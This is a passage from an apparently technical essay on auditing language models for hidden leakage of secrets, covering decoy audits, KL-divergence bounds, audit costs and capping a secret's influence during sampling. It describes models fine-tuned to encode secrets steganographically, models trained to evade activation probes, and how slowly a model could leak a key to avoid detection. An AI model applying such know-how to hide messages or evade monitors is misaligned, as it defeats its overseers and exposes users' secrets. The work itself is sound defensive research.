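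People could often detect the leak, and further fine-tuning removed it. Human annotators who knew what to look for correctly classified about 80 per cent of individual responses, often by noticing odd spellings or capital letters, and 86 to 91 per cent when they saw a normal response beside the altered one. When Meier and colleagues fine-tuned the models again on about 1,500 harmless examples, the share of correct bits fell from 96 to 65 per cent. After 7,000 examples it was 50 per cent, the level expected by chance.

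In *Now You (Still) See Me* (June 2026), Westphal, Douglas and colleagues, whose first models appeared in the discussion of decoy audits, tried the same with more than 175 times as many possible secrets. They trained five open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters to hide any four printable characters in 32 tokens. The models got 97 to 98 per cent of the bits right. That is still about one wrong bit per response, so all 32 bits were correct in only 38 to 62 per cent of responses. The best earlier model managed 87 per cent, but the researchers deliberately stopped training the new models early.

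How large a shift this requires depends on the sampling settings. Each bit determines which half of the vocabulary the next token should come from. If the sampler draws from the full distribution at a temperature of 1, an accuracy of 97 per cent means that the model puts 97 per cent of its probability, on average, on the correct half. If a decoy reverses the bit, that half gets only 3 per cent. The divergence is then at least

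0.97 · log₂(0.97 / 0.03) + 0.03 · log₂(0.03 / 0.97) = 4.7 bits

Replacing the secret with four other random characters would change 13 or 14 of the 32 bits on average. The total would be more than 60 bits, or about 2 bits per token, compared with 0.030 bits per number in the example of honest avoidance.

At a temperature near zero, a tiny shift in the raw probabilities would be enough. The published settings vary. Meier and colleagues generated their training texts at a temperature of 1.0 with top-p truncation at 0.5, which leaves only the most likely tokens. The June paper also used a temperature of 1.0 for text generated during training. In their earlier paper, Westphal and colleagues measured KL divergence on text made only of the most likely tokens. The settings behind the accuracy figures are less clear, so 2 bits per token is only a rough estimate.

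### Comparing models or comparing contexts

Westphal and colleagues rejected comparisons between a fine-tuned model and its original because harmless fine-tuning also changes the probabilities. They found that the divergence between their leaking models and the originals on 20 prompts was within the range typical of heavy fine-tuning.

The evidence for this is weaker than it seems. The typical range comes from earlier work on training models with human preferences, rather than from a harmless fine-tune of the same models. The proof that a model can hide a lot of data with very little divergence applies only at temperatures near zero.

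For text sampled at temperature 1, the KL bound sets a higher minimum. If a reader without the random numbers learns 0.5 bits per token, the leaking model must diverge by at least 0.5 bits per token on average from any distribution that doesn't depend on the secret, including that of an original model that ignored the secret. A divergence that large might be noticeable after light fine-tuning.

Even so, Westphal and colleagues are right that comparing models is inconclusive, because a harmless change in writing style could also shift the probabilities by more than 0.5 bits per token.

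Comparing contexts within one model avoids this problem, but the secret also influences honest models.

In the June paper, Westphal and colleagues kept the prompt fixed, changed only the secret, and tried to recover the secret from the models' internal activations. They succeeded to a substantial degree even with the original models, which had never been trained to leak. A model can represent something it has read without using it, so this result doesn't show that the original models' output depended on the secret. But it does suggest that comparing activations across contexts would raise suspicion about almost any model. A decoy audit compares output probabilities instead, where an honest model has at least some chance of showing no difference.

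An overseer can combine the two comparisons by running the decoy audit on both the fine-tuned model and the original, with the same prompts and decoys, and subtracting the original's result from the fine-tuned model's. If the original shows 0.03 bits per token and the fine-tuned version shows 2, fine-tuning has made the output depend much more on the secret. This method requires a trustworthy original, and an increase doesn't prove intent, since ordinary training also made OLMo leak more. But a large increase after training on, say, product manuals would be hard to explain innocently.

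Westphal and colleagues instead proposed activation probes, which are simple classifiers. Two types of probe used together detected all five of the June models. Further training against one type made the probes fail on all five, but they worked again when every prompt followed the same narrow template. The models trained to evade the probes leaked more accurately than before, with all 32 bits correct in 58 to 79 per cent of responses.

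It should be harder to train a model to evade a decoy audit than a probe. A model can rearrange its activations to hide the secret from a probe without making its output less informative, but it can't do the same with its output probabilities, because the KL bound still applies. The evasive models got about 98 to 99 per cent of the bits right, so their output probabilities should depend on the secret at least as strongly as before. Training against the audit could at most make a model leak more slowly, until its shifts are no larger than those of an honest model.

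### The two kinds of shift on one scale

We don't know how slowly a model would have to leak a secret to avoid detection, because nobody appears to have measured deliberate and accidental shifts in output in the same unit. The leakage study reports bits per secret, while the papers on trained models report the percentage of correct bits. Measuring both in bits per token would allow a direct comparison.

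Fano's inequality converts an error rate into a minimum amount of information, which allows a rough estimate of bits per token. Four random printable characters contain 26.3 bits, so the exact-match rates of 38 to 62 per cent in the June paper mean that those models passed at least 0.28 to 0.48 bits per token. For the commercial models, the rate depends on how much text the decoder needed. Gemini Pro's rate was about 0.15 bits per token if its 6.1 bits came from a single list of 20 numbers, or around 40 tokens, and 0.015 if they came from ten such lists.

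On these figures, the models trained to leak passed roughly 2 to 30 times as much information per token as an honest model under the worst conditions. Lists of random numbers are an extreme case, and the gap is probably wider in ordinary prose. But a model could also leak more slowly. At 0.015 bits per token, it could send a 128-bit encryption key in about 8,500 tokens, the length of a long report, and the average shift might look like ordinary suppression.

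A proper measurement would use an open model, so researchers have the full probabilities and control the sampler. They would fine-tune one copy to leak and another on harmless data, then run the same decoy audit on both copies and the original, at a fixed temperature and on several kinds of request. The harmless copy's result would show how much divergence an overseer has to tolerate, and therefore how much a dishonest model could leak without being detected.

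## What the audits cost, and what limiting the shift would cost instead

An audit runs the model several more times on text it has already written. Auditing a random 1 per cent of responses adds only a few per cent to an AI company's computing costs. It is harder to store private conversations, find the secrets in them and review false alarms. Auditing a small sample also protects model weights far better than it protects passwords, because a password fits into a single response. The alternative is to cap a secret's effect on the model's probabilities before each token is drawn, which protects every response but can make the text much less useful.

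### The price of one audit

A prefill takes less processor time per token than generation because the processor doesn't have to reload a large amount of stored data from memory for every token. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that a prefill processes 3 to 5 times as many tokens per second as generation when contexts are short, and elsewhere in the paper they give a typical range of 3 to 10 times.

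Suppose the factor is 4 and generating one token takes 1 unit of processor time, so processing a token in a prefill takes 0.25 units. The server also processes the customer's prompt in a prefill, so serving a response takes 0.25 units per prompt token and 1 unit per answer token. An audit with one replay and four decoys needs five prefills, each over both the prompt and the answer.

| | Long prompt | Short prompt |
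|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the prompt | 8,000 | 200 |
| Tokens in the answer | 500 | 500 |
| Cost of serving | 2,500 | 550 |
| Cost of the audit | 10,625 | 875 |
| Audit as a multiple of serving | 4.25 | 1.6 |
| Added cost of auditing 1 per cent of such responses | 4.3% | 1.6% |

A replay check alone would cost 0.85 times as much as serving for the long prompt and 0.32 times for the short one.

Audits of long prompts take a lot of compute because every decoy run has to process the whole prompt again. As the prompt grows, the multiple approaches 5, the number of prefills. Prefill speed matters less for long prompts than for short ones. With a prefill speed factor of 3, the multiple would be 4.5 for the long prompt and 2.1 for the short one. With a factor of 10, it would be 3.3 and 0.7.

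Serving software often stores the model's internal results for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them for the next request. A decoy audit can reuse only the results for the text before the password. The results at each position depend on all the tokens before it, so changing the password changes the results for every later token, even where the text is identical. If the password came after 7,900 of the 8,000 prompt tokens, each decoy run would process just 600 tokens, and the audit would cost 1.09 times as much as serving. But companies often put confidential material in the system prompt, which comes first, so an audit can rarely reuse this much.

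Stored results also reduce the computation needed for ordinary serving, which makes an audit larger by comparison. If the server had stored results for 7,000 of the 8,000 tokens, serving would take 750 units. An audit that started from scratch would take 14 times as much, so auditing 1 per cent of such responses would add 14 per cent to the computation needed to serve them.

Auditing a whole conversation at once costs the overseer much less than auditing each answer separately. Suppose a customer asks ten questions about an 8,000-token document, with 100 tokens in each question and 500 in each answer. Five prefills over the finished conversation give the distributions for all ten answers and cost 2.4 times as much as serving the conversation. Ten separate audits would cost about 19 times as much as serving it.

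### How many responses to audit

The rarer the leaks, the larger the sample has to be. To have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one leak, an audit needs to sample about 460 responses if one in 100 leaks, 46,000 if one in 10,000 does, and 4.6 million if one in a million does.

One suspicious response may not be convincing, especially when honest models also shift their probabilities. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that if 1 per cent of responses leak, an overseer who wants to catch at least 100 leaking responses needs to sample 12,460. To catch at least 1,000, the overseer needs to sample about 107,500. They assume that a large company sends out a terabyte of text a day in messages of 2 kilobytes, which makes 500 million messages. The larger sample would be about 0.02 per cent of one day's output.

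At a fixed audit rate, the chance of auditing part of a leak grows with the number of responses the leak needs. A terabyte of weights at 500 bits per response takes 16 billion responses, so even an overseer who audited one response in a million would pick about 16,000 of them. A 128-bit encryption key fits into one response, and an overseer who audits 1 per cent of traffic has a 1 per cent chance of picking it. If the model spreads the key over 100 responses, the chance of picking at least one rises to 63 per cent, but each response then carries little more than one bit, which is hard to tell from honest influence.

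Rinberg and colleagues compare random audits to the panopticon, a prison design in which inmates never know whether the guard is watching. An attacker who would lose a verified account if caught might not risk even a small chance of detection. They note that this deterrence works only if the attacker can't take everything in a single action, as he could with an encryption key.

The overseer should therefore audit responses more often when their context contains one of the most valuable secrets. If 1 per cent of responses have such a secret in their context, auditing all of them takes about as much compute as auditing a random 1 per cent of all traffic. He could also hold each of these responses until its audit finishes, which would prevent the leak as well as detect it. The five prefills can run in parallel, so the delay would be short, but the customer could no longer read the response as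 the model writes it.

### Costs outside the model

Reproducible serving may cost very little, since Cankaya got repeatable results from unmodified software. Turning off speculative decoding, which uses a small model to draft tokens, could cost more. Rinberg and colleagues report that speculative decoding often makes generation 1.5 to 2.5 times as fast. If it halved the cost of each generated token, turning it off would raise the cost of the short-prompt response from 300 units to 550, or by 83 per cent. Auditing 1 per cent of those responses would add only 2.9 per cent.

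A company therefore has good reason to keep speculative decoding and choose a version that the overseer can check. Some versions accept a drafted token only if the large model would have produced the same one, so the replay check works as before. Others accept any token to which the large model assigns a high enough probability. In those versions, the large model's probabilities no longer describe how the tokens were drawn, and the overseer would have to replay the small model too.

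Closing other channels takes away features that customers use. Rinberg and colleagues recommend sending replies at a steady pace, padding or truncating them, hiding token probabilities and not letting users set seeds. A developer who uses token probabilities to measure a model's confidence could no longer do so.

The log of prompts, answers and seeds is cheap to store, since a terabyte of text a day is small for a company of that size. Privacy is a more serious concern, because the log contains customers' private conversations and the secrets the audit is supposed to protect. The company could reduce the risk by choosing the sample as soon as the answers leave the server and deleting everything else, but then it couldn't go back and check a response it had deleted. Rinberg and colleagues suggest counting suspicious tokens under pseudonyms that change regularly, and looking more closely at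 a user only when the count passes a set limit.

A separate verification server needs its own copy of the model, which takes up the same amount of memory however many responses it audits. The extra hardware would matter little to a company with thousands of servers, but a company with two would need a third. Someone could also steal the weights from this copy, though the server only has to report a verdict, so the company can block almost all its other outgoing traffic. The server's software can be slow and simple, which makes it easier to trust, but slower software makes every audit more expensive.

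The overseer has to find the secrets before he can insert decoys. A company can search for its own passwords because it knows them, but it needs software to find names and numbers in customers' documents. In *DP-Fusion*, Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025) tested three such programs on 690 mentions of people in court cases. The best program missed 3.9 per cent of the mentions, and the others missed 14 and 19 per cent. About 23 per cent of the items the best program marked as names weren't names.

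If the overseer in a decoy audit replaces nine mentions of a name but misses the tenth, the model can still read the real name in every counterfactual context, and the audit may find no shift. If the best program missed each mention independently, it would leave at least one of ten in place 33 per cent of the time. Searching for exact copies of every name the program found would catch most of the missed mentions, but not initials or nicknames.

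False alarms may cost more than the computing. Suppose the company with 500 million responses a day audits 1 per cent of them, and 0.1 per cent of honest responses raise an alarm. Its staff would have to review 5,000 false alarms a day. If one response in a million leaked, the audits would include about five real leaks a day, so about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. Grouping responses by user or machine and combining the evidence within each group would reduce the number of reviews but delay the detection of small leaks.

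A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but can make a defence nearly useless. *StegoGuard-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026) tested a filter that looks for hidden messages in the text and rewrites suspicious responses. When the filter rewrote every response, it prevented full recovery of 103 of 104 messages hidden in the choice of synonyms. When it rewrote only the responses flagged by a detector with a low false-alarm rate, it prevented full recovery of one. A more sensitive setting stopped more messages but altered 35 of 104 clean responses. A decoy audit has better evidence than this filter because it uses the model's probabilities, but its false-alarm rate on real traffic is still unknown.

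### Capping the influence of a secret

Instead of measuring a secret's influence after the fact, the overseer can limit it while the model writes. Thareja and colleagues developed such a method to paraphrase documents without revealing personal information. In its simplest form, it has four steps for each token:

1. Run the model on the full context to get the private distribution.
2. Run it on a copy with underscores in place of the sensitive text to get the public distribution.
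3. Mix the two, giving the private distribution as much weight as possible without letting the mixture diverge from the public distribution by more than a set cap.
4. Draw the token from the mixture and add it to both contexts.

They measure the divergence with

D₂(P ‖ Q) = ln [sum over all tokens of P(token)² / Q(token)]

and apply the cap in both directions, from the mixture to the public distribution and back. The divergence never falls as the private distribution gets more weight, so a simple search finds the largest weight that the cap allows.

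Suppose the public distribution gives Monday and Tuesday 0.50 each, and a dishonest model puts all its probability on Monday to send a full bit. With a cap of 0.01, the private distribution gets a weight of about 0.10, so Monday's probability in the mixture is 0.55. A receiver without the random numbers then learns only 0.0072 bits. The model doesn't have to cooperate, because the sampler does the mixing, and the overseer can check the mixing by replaying both runs.

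D₂ is never smaller than the KL divergence in nats, so dividing the cap on D₂ by ln 2 gives an upper limit in bits per token. A cap of 0.01 allows at most 0.0144 bits per token. In a 900-token answer, that is at most 13 bits, compared with 130 bits for a cap of 0.1.

As before, the guarantee fails if the receiver has the random numbers. The public distribution must also not depend on the secret. Thareja and colleagues use as many underscores as the sensitive text has tokens, so the public run reveals the secret's length. An overseer could prevent this by padding all secrets to the same length.

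The bits also add up over many responses. At 13 bits per response, ten responses could in principle contain a whole 128-bit key. The overseer could limit the total number of bits allowed for each secret and replace the secret when that limit is reached.

A KL limit applies to an average over the sampler's random draws, so an occasional response can reveal much more than the limit. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) describes a stricter option, meant to stop models from reproducing copyrighted works in their training data. It calls a model k-near access-free if, for every such work, the model's output distribution stays within k bits of the distribution of a "safe" model trained without the work. Measuring this distance by the largest ratio of probabilities for any output ensures that no event is more than 2<sup>k</sup> times as likely as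 it is with the safe model.

The same calculation works for a secret in the context. An unaided guess at a random four-digit PIN has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. If including the PIN in the context makes no response more than 2³ = 8 times as likely, someone who reads the response has at most an 8 in 10,000 chance of guessing it.

Vyas and colleagues apply their limit to training data, so it could cover some secrets in a model's weights, which can't be replaced with decoys or underscores in the context. They split the training data in two so that each protected work is missing from one half, train a model on each half, and use both models to restrict the output of the original. They report little loss of quality in small experiments. But the method works only if someone knows which records contain the secret. If both models learned the same hidden aim from their halves of the data,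 using one to restrict the other wouldn't remove it.

A limit strict enough to protect copyright may be too loose to protect a password. Vyas and colleagues point out that a few leaked bits are unlikely to infringe copyright but can seriously violate someone's privacy. Even for copyright, *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can meet their definition and still enable verbatim copying, partly because the definition guarantees nothing about many prompts taken together.

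### What the cap does to the text

Thareja and colleagues used a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to paraphrase passages from 100 court cases under different caps. They then asked a four-option multiple-choice question about each passage and had an attacker try to pick the real names, dates or codes from five candidates. The limits in bits are calculated from the caps.

| Paraphrase | Limit in bits per token | Correct answers | Attacker's success |
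|---|---|---|---|
| From the full text | none | 98% | 63% |
| Cap of 10 | 14.4 | 85% | 56% |
| Cap of 5 | 7.2 | 60% | 46% |
| Cap of 0.1 | 0.14 | 38% | 29% |
| Cap of 0.01 | 0.014 | 37% | 26% |
| From redacted text | 0 | 34% | 28% |

Guessing would answer 25 per cent of the questions correctly and give the attacker a 20 per cent success rate. A typical token has only about 1 bit of entropy, so limits of 7.2 and 14.4 bits give no protection. Only the caps of 0.1 and below give a useful guarantee, and at those caps the paraphrases were hardly better than redacted text. With about 100 questions, the difference between 34 and 38 per cent could easily be due to chance.

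The results for medical records look better, but they may overstate how well the cap works. With a cap of 10, the attacker's average success fell from 69 to 17 per cent, while the paraphrases were almost as similar to the original as uncapped ones (0.83 against 0.84 on a scale where redacted text scored 0.50). That 17 per cent is below the 20 per cent expected from guessing, so the attack may have worked badly on these texts. The model also wasn't leaking information on purpose. One that was doing so could, with a cap of 10, raise Monday's probability from 0.50 to over 0.999 and send nearly a full bit per token.

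There is some evidence that a cap also limits deliberate influence. Thareja and colleagues gave a model several documents to read, one of which contained planted instructions to repeat a fixed phrase, and treated that document as the sensitive text. The model repeated the phrase 51 per cent of the time without a cap, 0.2 per cent of the time with a cap of 5, and never with a cap of 1 or less. However, repeating a phrase exactly requires a large shift at several tokens in a row, and a hidden message can use much smaller shifts.

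The questions about court cases were a hard test because the answers often depended on the protected details. If an agent writes a product description with an irrelevant password in its context, the two distributions should be nearly the same, and even a tight cap would change little. A cap therefore reduces quality least in the cases where a decoy audit also works best. If a task needs the secret, the audit's total is only hard to interpret, while the cap makes the answer itself worse.

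### Choosing between an audit and a cap

| | Audit of a random 1 per cent, with four decoys | Cap on every response |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | An estimate of the average leak, which can miss rare leaks | A maximum for every secret, averaged over the sampler's draws |
| Added computing, 8,000-token prompt | 4.3% | Up to 100% |
| Added computing, 200-token prompt | 1.6% | Up to 100% |
| Loss of usefulness | None | Small if the task doesn't need the secret, large if it does |

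Capping the shift doubles the computation because the model has to generate every token from two contexts. If the overseer wants separate caps for several kinds of secret, such as names and dates, each kind requires one more run of the model.

For a single response, though, the cap adds at most the cost of serving the response once more, while an audit with four decoys adds 1.6 to 4.25 times that cost. The audit is cheaper overall only because the overseer can skip 99 per cent of responses. If only 1 per cent of responses have a valuable secret in their context, the overseer can cap just those, which protects all of them and adds at most about 1 per cent to the computing bill.

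An agent can't type a password into a login form under a tight cap, because the password contains far more bits than the cap allows. The overseer would have to lift the cap for that field and apply it everywhere else, including the model's private reasoning. A simpler design would let the model write a placeholder and have other software fill in the password, so the model never sees it.
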